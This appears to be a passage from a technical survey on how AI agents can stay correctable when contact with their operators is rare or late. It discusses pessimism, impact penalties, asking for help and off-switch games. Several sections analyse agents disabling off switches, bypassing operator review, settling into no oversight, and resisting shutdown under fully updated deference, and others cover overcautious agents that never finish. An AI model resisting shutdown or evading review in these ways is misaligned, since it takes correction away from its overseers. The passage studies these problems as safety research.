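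| Planning rule | When the agent takes the +10/−20 gamble |
|---|---|
| Average | Always |
| Average minus k standard deviations | k below 1/3 |
| Average of the worst fraction α of cases | α above 0.6 |
| Worst case among models covering β | β below 0.8 |
| Worst case overall | Never |

Pessimism of this kind protects the operator only if β is high enough to include the hypotheses that predict disaster. An agent with β = 0.75 is "75 per cent pessimistic" in Cohen and Hutter's terms, but in this example it considers only the good hypothesis, because its probability, 0.8, exceeds β. The agent would take the gamble even if the possible loss were a million, which an ordinary expected-value agent would refuse.

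Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, the agent probably never causes a kind of event that has never happened before, even if nobody has defined the event or thought of it. The proof uses a look-alike of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the look-alike keeps a constant share c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough for the agent to take the look-alike into account, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, hands the decision to a mentor.

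The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world model. If c · w is 0.01, for example, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires β = 0.9999. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by having the mentor make many of the early decisions while the agent watches, which designers could do before a contact gap begins.

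The guarantee holds only if the true world is among the agent's models, actual rewards stay above zero, and the agent can reach its mentor. The calculation is also intractable except for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter prove that requests to the mentor eventually become rare and that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but neither result establishes when the agent could safely lose contact. The agent needs the mentor most in new situations where every plan might end in disaster. However, designers could use a stored policy they already know to be safe as the mentor, instead of a person.

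### Limiting side effects

Designers can also restrict how much the agent changes the world, whatever the true objective turns out to be. Krakovna and colleagues subtract an impact penalty, weighted by λ, from the task reward. They want an agent that walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few steps, but that still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, but a penalty can permit it because the reward for making one is large, while the reward for a slightly shorter walk is small.

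Their measure of impact is relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with a baseline such as having done nothing:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in the set S, and R measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach x. Suppose there are ten states, the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing, and the +10/−20 action puts two of them permanently out of reach. Then d is 0.2. If λ is 10, the penalty is 2, which is less than the average gain of 4, so the agent still acts. If λ is 30, the penalty is 6 and the agent stays off.

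Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by the agent's ability to pursue other goals, an approach they call attainable utility preservation. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The reasoning is that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Broken factory equipment, for example, cannot make any kind of widget. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In one grid world, five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. The penalised agent in the previous section's late-correction experiment used the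 same idea.

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its baseline, the state it compares the present with to judge its side effects. Krakovna and colleagues put an agent in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible change. When the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without the rescue. The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and to follow the consequences of both options far enough ahead to catch delayed damage.

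Another test examined whether an agent would disable its off switch. An agent that escapes shutdown becomes more able to pursue its goals, so a penalty for lost ability alone gives it no reason to leave the switch intact. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. With this penalty, their agent left the switch alone and passed all five of their tests when it planned several steps ahead, but it disabled the switch when it planned only one step ahead. Penalising gains can therefore help prevent an agent from obstructing shutdown, though Krakovna and colleagues warn that it also discourages desirable changes.

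These results come from small grid worlds where a program can compute what is reachable. For software agents, designers can instead restrict actions by type. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an action as having side effects if it changes some designated external thing, such as a payment ledger, a database or another person's inbox, and the agent alone cannot undo the change freely and at once. By that definition, an agent that has lost contact could keep reasoning and writing drafts but would have to hold its emails and payments. Agents can also learn which actions are reversible from the order in which observations occur, an approach that *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) attributes to Grinsztajn and colleagues. The same paper describes training tool-using agents on examples of what not to do,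 and reports that none of the variants learned to ask for clarification when a task was ambiguous.

### Predicting the operator's decision

An agent might also try to do what the operator would have decided if asked, an approach called counterfactual oversight. Before the gap, the operator rules on a range of proposed actions, and a model learns to predict those rulings. During the gap, the agent runs each proposed action through the model and treats the predicted ruling as if the operator had made it. This approach is appealing because it keeps human judgement as the standard without requiring a person to be present for every decision.

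Following such a prediction is as useful as asking an operator who is wrong just as often, and the system doesn't have to wait for an answer.

That comparison assumes that the model contains information about the case that the agent's own 80/20 estimate leaves out. It might, if the operator has ruled on similar cases and the agent has not taken those rulings into account. If the estimate already reflects them, the model can only predict that a rational operator would say yes with probability 0.8. An agent that follows the more likely answer then acts every time and averages 4, the same as without the model. The prediction would be right 80 per cent of the time but would not improve the result, because it would be wrong in every bad case. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of such a model, and designers need to know how many of the operator's vetoes it would predict.

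Designers could instead let the agent act only if the predicted chance of approval is at least, say, 95 per cent. In this example, the agent would then stay off. This requirement makes the agent pessimistic about approval, and it does not specify what the agent should do with proposals that fall short.

Predicted approval is also limited by what the operator can recognise as dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we could trust the mentor never to take those actions. An agent that predicts whether the operator would allow an action may therefore predict approval that the operator would regret, particularly if the agent can choose how to word the request. It is safer to limit the agent to actions the operator might take, and Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take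 an action its mentor would never take. But this limit also rules out good plans the operator would not have thought of.

The designers must also decide which hypothetical operator's answers the model should predict. If the controllers of a distant spacecraft were asked now, they would answer from information that is a day old. They might answer differently if they had the craft's current readings and a week to study them. The second answer is presumably more useful, but the model has few examples to learn from because the real controllers never have the current readings.

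### Why caution needs a safe default

So far staying off has been worth zero. Suppose instead that it is worth −30, because other people depend on what the agent is doing. The worst-case planner now compares −20 with −30 and acts. An agent that averages over the worst cases also acts at any value of α, as does one that follows Cohen and Hutter's rule at any value of β. An agent that subtracts standard deviations acts unless k is above about 2.8. These agents are as cautious as before, but their caution now leads them to take the gamble it used to prevent, with its 20 per cent chance of losing 20.

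The result is worse if staying off loses 30 but the designers told the agent it loses nothing. The worst-case planner then stays off and loses 30 for certain, when the most it could have lost by acting was 20. Side-effect penalties are especially prone to this mistake because they measure harm from a baseline of inaction. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road with coffee in the car, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee anyway, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but find it hard to define such a baseline without reference to the task.

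Inverse reward design also depends on a choice of default, though less visibly. Adding a constant to every reward under one candidate objective doesn't affect an agent that plans for the average, but it can change what a worst-case planner chooses. If the designers set the reward of one action to zero under every candidate objective, that action becomes the default, and the worst-case planner will choose it unless an alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points. When the robot is very unsure, it tries to stay where it is if the zero is set at its starting position, and to do something familiar if the zero is set at the average behaviour from the design maps. The average-behaviour zero point worked best in Lavaland, which they attribute to the similarity between the test maps and the design maps.

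A better default restores the protection. If the agent has a third option that is certain to be worth −2, such as finishing the current job slowly and then stopping, the worst-case planner prefers it to both −20 and −30, and an agent that subtracts k standard deviations chooses it if k is above one half. The designers have to find such an option in advance and make sure that the agent can still carry it out when contact fails. The option also has to remain safe for as long as the loss of contact might last. Holding position may be safe for an hour but fatal after a week if the battery runs down, so the default often needs to be a policy that responds to changing conditions.

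### The opposite fault: too much caution

An agent with a safe default can use it so often that it does nothing useful. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore earns a reward of 1 but carries a scaled penalty of λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

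If the agent's beliefs are correct and its payoffs include everything the operator cares about, it loses by being more cautious than the expected payoff justifies. Suppose it is offered 100 independent gambles, each with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20. An agent that takes them all can expect to gain 400, while one that always stays off gains nothing. The argument for extra caution is that the beliefs and payoffs are probably wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Turner and colleagues suggest treating λ as the designers' judgment of how badly they may have misstated the objective. The right amount of caution is difficult to calculate because it depends on errors the designers don't know about.

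Designers tune the penalty weight, λ, by trial. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever performed best according to the designers' true preferences, but that performance can be scored only in simulation. Turner and colleagues propose a more realistic method, which is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. How well the resulting setting works still depends on how closely the trials resemble conditions during the period when operators cannot intervene.

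Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the caution automatically while the agent works. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each possible action, and the agent pays a penalty according to how far those scores differ from the scores of a conservative baseline action. After each step the weight on the penalty changes:

λ(next) = λ + η · (loss − α)

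Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful step and less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes loss, so that an agent with a high enough λ always has a harmless choice.

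They tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations such as deception and theft. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as loss. The results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, show the price of caution:

| Agent | Violations | Average reward |
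|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Calibrated, α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Calibrated, α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Calibrated, α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No constraint | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Always choosing the baseline reduced reward by about a third compared with the unconstrained agent. The loosest calibrated setting removed about two fifths of the violations without reducing reward. Reducing violations without losing reward may not be possible in tasks where harmful actions earn more than they do in this game. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling an average rate does not suit extremely rare catastrophes, since a single one may be intolerable however harmless the other steps were.

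Contact gaps also make it harder for the agent to adjust its caution, because it can do so only when it learns what harm it has done. Overman and Bayati show that if reports arrive up to D steps late, the bound on the rate of harm after t steps rises by D/(t + 1). With reports 1,000 steps late, the bound is 10 percentage points higher after about 10,000 steps, and for the first 1,000 steps it is too loose to be useful. Unless the agent can measure the harm itself, it keeps its last λ until reports resume, even if conditions during the gap are more dangerous than any it met before.

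## Methods and models for rare, late or limited contact

An operator who can only sometimes be reached can still prevent much of the harm an agent might do, as long as the agent asks at the right moments and the answers arrive in time. How often the agent has to ask depends on how well it can apply earlier answers to new situations.

### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces a series of situations. In each one, the agent either acts on its own or asks a mentor what they would do and copies it. The payoff for each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has a high average payoff,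 but only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

regret = ∏ μₜ(mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(agent's action)

where μₜ is the payoff function at step t. If the mentor would get through with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.94, the regret is 0.05. Learning theorists usually ask only that the average regret per step approach zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare. Plaut and colleagues want the total to approach zero as T grows, and they also want the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

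Asking would be of little use if each answer applied only to the situation that prompted it. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation, that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

For example, two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the situations are encoded, but it must be able to tell how far the current situation is from earlier ones.

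Even with this assumption, no method works in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose questions become rare, there are cases where its regret approaches 1, meaning it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the next. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections.

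Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and L is 1. Each wrong guess then adds an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks only a few hundred questions will guess wrongly nearly 500,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 100,000. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance, so it would still need to ask.

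The way around this is to assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must meet one of two conditions. The first is finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations the class can label in every possible way. This works if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The second is finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter limit that works even if an adversary picks each situation. These are the same conditions under which learning is possible when mistakes are harmless.

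The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, queries the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of any candidate that disagrees with the answer. This limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The agent also queries the mentor whenever its chosen action is one the mentor has never taken in a similar situation, which limits the damage any one departure can do. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a query shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

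Both quantities approach zero as the planned length of the run increases. They do not necessarily fall during a single run, because an agent planning for a longer run sets a stricter standard of similarity from the start. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. A reckless mentor has little chance of avoiding catastrophe, so an agent can do as well as that mentor without being safe.

### Actions that change what comes next

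The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If the agent's choices led it into a hopeless situation, the comparison would measure only whether the mentor could have done better from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. It illustrates the difference with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot then undo the choice.

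They show that an agent with a mentor can still do nearly as well as the mentor, while its average loss of reward per step and its rate of asking both approach zero. The proof requires no changes to the agent. Each time the agent departs from the mentor's behaviour, it may change the probabilities of all later states, so a small error can reduce reward on every remaining step. But if the total regret in the catastrophe model, now measured as a sum, is r, the total loss of reward is at most (T + 1) × r. Since r approaches zero, the loss per step does too.

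The condition on r explains why the catastrophe model's requirement is so strict. If the average regret approached zero but the total regret did not, multiplying the total by T could give a loss far larger than all the reward available.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of similarity, full observation of the state and a known class of policies, and it becomes slow and makes many queries as the number of dimensions grows.

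### If the answers come late

In both papers the mentor answers within the same step, before the agent acts. Neither paper analyses late answers, so what follows is the author's own inference from the structure of the 2025 algorithm.

Answers to that algorithm's random checks can arrive late, because the agent commits to an action before asking and uses the reply only to adjust its weights for later steps. If replies take D steps, the agent can run D + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, so each copy has its reply before its next turn. This multiplies the bound on the number of mistakes by about D + 1. For a fixed delay, regret from this source still approaches zero.

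Questions about unfamiliar states are different, because the agent copies the answer immediately. Without it, the agent must act on a guess in exactly the states where nothing limits the damage. The rates in the 2025 paper imply roughly how many questions of each kind an agent would ask over a million steps, if we ignore constant and logarithmic factors:

| Dimensions of the state | Random checks (answer can be late) | Unfamiliar states (answer must be prompt) |
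|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 285,000 |

With few dimensions, nearly all the questions can wait. With ten, more than a third are urgent.

After asking an urgent question, the agent could hold still until the reply arrives, if holding is safe and the situation does not change while it waits. It then loses at most D steps of reward per question, and since questions become rare, the average loss approaches zero. But the holding state has to be extremely safe. If the agent waits 10 steps per question, and each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, waiting alone adds a risk of about 10 per cent over the whole run with two dimensions, and about 94 per cent with ten.

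If no answer comes, the mentor's earlier answers still apply near the states where they were given. Copying an old answer from a state at distance r adds a risk of at most L × r. An agent can therefore work through a contact gap with a known limit on its losses as long as it stays near those states, but it has no guarantee elsewhere. This is a reason to ask many questions before the gap begins. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, which would reduce the number of states it has to ask about. For cases where there is no mentor, they also mention learning caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person might after food poisoning, though their model does not cover this.

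The impossibility result still holds, since delay can only make the agent's problem harder. A spacecraft with a long but predictable delay could keep much of the guarantee if it can wait safely, while a fast-moving car would keep only the benefit of what it had already learned.

### When the operator must choose where to look

These models assume that the mentor always has time to answer. *The Oversight Game* instead treats the operator's attention as something both sides must use sparingly. At each step, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The agent chooses either to "play", which carries out the proposal, or to "ask", which offers it for review. At the same time, the operator chooses either to "trust" or to "oversee". The operator can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the operator oversees. Otherwise, the proposal goes ahead.

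The operator cannot override an agent that plays. This restriction is deliberate and represents settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible. Safety therefore depends on the agent volunteering for review.

Its main theorem concerns an agent that considers switching from asking to playing in one state, while the operator's behaviour stays the same. If the switch does not reduce the agent's own expected value, it does not reduce the operator's either. The theorem requires two conditions:

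- The game must be a Markov potential game. This means that a single shared function records every change in value that either player can bring about by changing their own behaviour.
- The operator must not benefit directly from being asked. More precisely, the part of the operator's value that lies outside the shared function must not fall when the agent stops asking.

An operator who relies on the agent's questions to keep up with events might violate the second condition.

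Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, but the theorem then adds little, because whatever helps one obviously helps the other. It is harder to make that reward match what the operator wants. The paper's reward penalizes unsafe actions and subtracts a small amount each time the agent asks and each time the operator looks. The penalty requires someone to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent may reduce the operator's value by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that allows a loss of 4, so small differences can matter over a long run.

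A second theorem states that if any pair of behaviours avoids all unsafe actions, then one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without allowing unsafe actions. Another stable outcome is that the agent always plays and the operator always trusts. If only the agent starts asking, nobody reviews its proposals, and if only the operator starts looking, there are no proposals to review. Either change lowers the reward without preventing any harm. The players may therefore settle into having no oversight, however large the penalty for unsafe actions.

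The risk of neglect depends on how often the operator reviews the agent's questions. In the paper's first experiment, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50 and a question carries a penalty of 0.1. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe and review would prevent it, asking is worthwhile as long as the operator reviews more than 0.2 per cent of questions, counting only the immediate penalty. If the action has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If an overloaded operator reviewed one question in ten, the agent would not ask about such actions and would carry them out unreviewed.

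That first experiment uses a version of Lavaland, the grid world from the work on inverse reward design. The designers trained the base policy on a map without lava, then placed lava at three points on its usual route. Review replaced the proposed action with a random one that avoided lava, so the simulated operator could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal. Both players learned separately from the shared reward. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50 to 28 per cent. Starting at 50 per cent probably helped the players avoid neglect, because one often happened to ask while the other was overseeing.

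The second experiment turned 144 tool-use tasks into small decision problems. In one, a user asks an assistant to give guests access to a smart lock without making clear who the guests are or how long the access should last. Two separately fine-tuned copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the operator. After training on 114 tasks, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of the risky states in the remaining 30 tasks and in 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. The operator looked in 99.8 per cent of the risky states and 2.7 per cent of the safe ones.

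This is good evidence that two learners can coordinate their attention without talking to each other. It is much weaker evidence about human supervision, because the operator was a language model trained alongside the agent, it was always available, and the rules made a transition safe whenever the agent asked and the operator looked.

### When the operator sees less than the agent

A supervisor who answers every question may still lack the facts needed to answer well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the agent and the operator different private information, while keeping their payoffs identical and the operator perfectly rational. It illustrates the result with an agent that helps a user delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern kind. All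 four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the agent always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user therefore refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

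The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits for the user's answer only when the code is modern. Legacy code then contributes +3 and −1. When the agent asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. They can infer this only because the agent does not ask about legacy code. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An agent that serves the user perfectly therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the user is rational and answers at once.

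The problem disappears if the agent can first report which kind of code it has. The user can then approve exactly the two good combinations, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2 with the agent waiting every time. If the user is out of contact, the agent's best option is to run legacy code and leave modern code alone, which is worth 0.5. The paper proves more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it observes, there is always an optimal plan in which it defers every time.

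Partly improving communication can make an agent defer less. The paper proves that adding one more possible message can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A maintenance agent proposes to restart a pump. Only the agent knows which of three faults the pump has, and only the operator knows which of three conditions, X, Y or Z, the plant is in. All nine combinations are equally likely. Not restarting is worth 0.

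| Plant condition | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | +4 | −2 |
| Y | +3 | −2 | +4 |
| Z | −1 | −5 | −5 |

Without any message, the best plan is for the agent always to wait and for the operator to allow the restart in X and Y. The payoffs in the allowed cases add up to 10, an average of 1.11. If the agent has an indicator with two settings, its best use is to separate fault 2 from fault 3, because the operator should allow a restart only in X for fault 2 and only in Y for fault 3. That leaves no setting for fault 1, so the agent restarts the pump without waiting when it finds that fault and accepts the loss of 1 in condition Z. The total is 5 + 4 + 4 = 13, or 1.44 on average, whereas always waiting with the same indicator would give at most 12. With three settings, the agent can signal every fault, so it always waits and the total is 14.

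The two-setting indicator improves the result and reduces deference, because it makes the operator's judgement more valuable on some questions than on others. A low-bandwidth link to a remote agent could have the same effect. Designers who want the agent to defer may therefore do better to leave the link out of the decision, or give it enough bandwidth for a full report, than to rely on a partial report.

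Giving the operator more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant of the file example with three system versions, the agent always waits if the operator knows only the first digit of the version number, and the payoff is 1. If the operator knows the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the agent runs one kind of code without asking. A similar effect can occur when the operator draws no conclusions from being asked. Extra information can then even lower the payoff, which could give the agent a reason to withhold it.

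By construction, the agent in these examples bypasses the operator only when doing so raises their shared payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that this may still be undesirable, because a payoff function may not capture everything the operator cares about, and a small gain in payoff may then not be worth the loss of control. It leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. The model also has a single round and no penalty for asking questions, so it shows that unequal information can reduce deference even without delay or burden on the operator.

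### Planning to hand over control

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) describes a planning problem for machines that can do part of a task alone but sometimes need a person. Such a machine has to be able to reach a state where it can safely wait for an answer, and must not stray too far from one. A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. Otherwise it has reached a dead end. A Mars rover in safe mode stays in a live state by keeping its battery charged, staying in touch with the control centre and waiting for instructions. If it runs the battery down and cannot recharge it, it has reached a dead end, because no instruction can help it.

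The rover Curiosity can stop and wait, but by Zilberstein's account its plans do not include human actions. The same is true of a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose planning leaves out the possibility that its owner could carry it upstairs. Such a system cannot determine whether it will stay in a live state, so its designers must establish that separately. A more capable system includes human actions in its plan, along with the chance that they come late or go wrong. Zilberstein calls it strong if it always maintains a safe state under its model of the person, and weak otherwise. The definition assumes that the person eventually acts, so it covers slow operators and temporary gaps in contact, but not an operator who never returns.

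Driving shows how early a handover has to begin. Zilberstein cites research in which drivers failed to slow down enough for a curve unless they had scanned it about 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it. At 90 km/h a car covers 125 to 200 metres in that time. If its sensors recognise a difficulty only 100 metres ahead, the driver has 4 seconds to respond to a request for help, which is probably too little. A strong system would have to slow down before it knew whether there was a difficulty, or be able to stop safely without the driver.

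A planner with enough time can check every state it might reach and avoid the dead ends. This is rarely possible for large problems, so Zilberstein proposes ranking the aims: first stay in a live state, and only then reach the goal as efficiently as possible. Under this ranking, no saving in time could justify a route on which the car would be stranded if the driver failed to respond. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can often cover every threat to safety even if it does not yet include a complete route to the goal, but the paper reports no experiment. In practice, almost any route carries some chance of a dead end, so designers would still have to decide how small a chance to ignore.

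Staying in live states is also a weaker requirement than ordinary safety. A cleaning robot that has smashed a vase is still in a live state if it can finish the floor. The requirement mainly protects recovery, the third test of control, so designers need separate limits on what the agent may damage.

The agent must also know when to ask. Zilberstein mentions earlier work on neglect time, which is how long a system can go without attention before its performance falls below a set level. This suggests that the agent should ask while its neglect time is still longer than the operator's likely response time. Before a planned gap in contact, the neglect time must exceed the length of the gap. An agent can estimate its need for help from how far the current case is from familiar ones, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues, or learn that need from penalties, as in *The Oversight Game*.

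The operator's side of the rule is harder to estimate, because people change. Zilberstein notes that operators gain skill, sometimes from very little experience, and that they take longer to switch tasks when they are tired or absorbed in something else. An agent that learned its operator's habits on quiet days could easily ask too late on a busy one.

To guard against human error, Zilberstein suggests that a strong system might override human actions that lead to dead ends, which would conflict with corrigibility. An override could save a rover from a mistaken command, but the system could also reject a correct command if its model of the world is wrong. Permanent shutdown is a dead end by his definition, since the system can no longer reach its goal. A planner that ranked live states above everything else would therefore have a reason to refuse a permanent shutdown order, unless its designers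 exempted shutdown from the rule.

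## Objections that learning ends deference or starts from a wrong model

The methods described so far suit an agent that still has something to learn from its operator and considers the operator's true objective possible. Critics of assistance games doubt that agents will keep meeting these conditions. Some also doubt that behaviour can reveal what people want, or that people's preferences are consistent enough to learn. A contact gap is relevant to each of these doubts because it interrupts both learning and correction.

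### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that an uncertain agent defers only until it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Ideal target*, gives a name to what such an agent is really pursuing. The ideal target is the agent's utility function in the actual world, or its expected value once the agent has updated on all the evidence it can reach. If chocolate is worth €8 to the agent in worlds with a blue sky and €5 in other worlds, its ideal target values chocolate at €8, even if the agent has yet to look up. His objection has four premises:

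1. The agent defers because the operator knows something about the ideal target that the agent does not.
2. If the operator's behaviour reflects that knowledge, the agent can acquire it by watching and asking.
3. Once the agent has acquired it, the operator's orders contain no news, so the agent has no reason to follow them.
4. The ideal target may differ from what the operator wants, because people wrote the rule by which the agent learns and may have written it badly.

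The agent then ends up pursuing a wrong objective with no reason to accept correction. It may also resist shutdown earlier, because it can predict that staying on to finish learning will serve the ideal target better.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, works through a version of Yudkowsky's example (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley). An agent thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The agent concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and considers what to do next. Suppose the right product scores 100 by its ideal target and the wrong one scores 0:

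| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | h |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then make it | 100, less the cost of finding out |

Here h is the score that people's own efforts would get under the agent's ideal target. Without the last option, the agent accepts shutdown if h is above 50. If a hundred theories were still equally likely, any guess would score 1, so the agent would accept shutdown if h were above 1, which is why an uncertain agent might be expected to defer. But the last option scores nearly 100 however many theories remain, so the agent prefers it unless h is almost as high.

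Designers might try to remove that option by making the agent believe it cannot learn its target from human behaviour, but this would also remove its reason to shut down. The agent obeys an order because the order is evidence about its target, and with that belief it would learn nothing from the programmer's lunge.

In an exchange that Alexander published, Russell replied that the agent in the example is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every objective outside the three a probability of zero. He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it. If the agent is unsure whether people would allow it to keep observing, because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should ask. Russell saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops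 exploring when it expects no more evidence worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expected that the average of its remaining beliefs would still be far from human values at that point, under any learning rule anyone can now write.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a learning rule achieves. Russell compared it to writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, which is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he denied that this progress extends to shutdown, arguing that an agent with a faulty rule would not let people edit the rule. Alexander did not take a side. He thought the dispute depended on whether an agent can end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

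Russell added that a small error in the objective might be tolerable. If the agent still gave people at least 99.9 per cent of the benefit they would get from one with the true objective, he argued, they would probably be far better off than without its help. This is right as he states it, but the condition is about outcomes, not how similar the objectives look. An objective could include 999 of the 1,000 things people care about, and the outcome that best satisfies it might still sacrifice the missing one completely.

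A more direct reply assumes that the true objective is among the agent's candidates. If the agent then refuses to shut down, it believes that staying on will serve people better. Either it is right and the shutdown would have been a mistake by people's own standards, or it is wrong about the facts, an error that more capable agents should make less often. On this view, the danger in Yudkowsky's example comes entirely from the true objective being missing from the candidates. The score for shutting down may also be too low, since people would normally use a repaired version of the agent afterwards instead of working without one.

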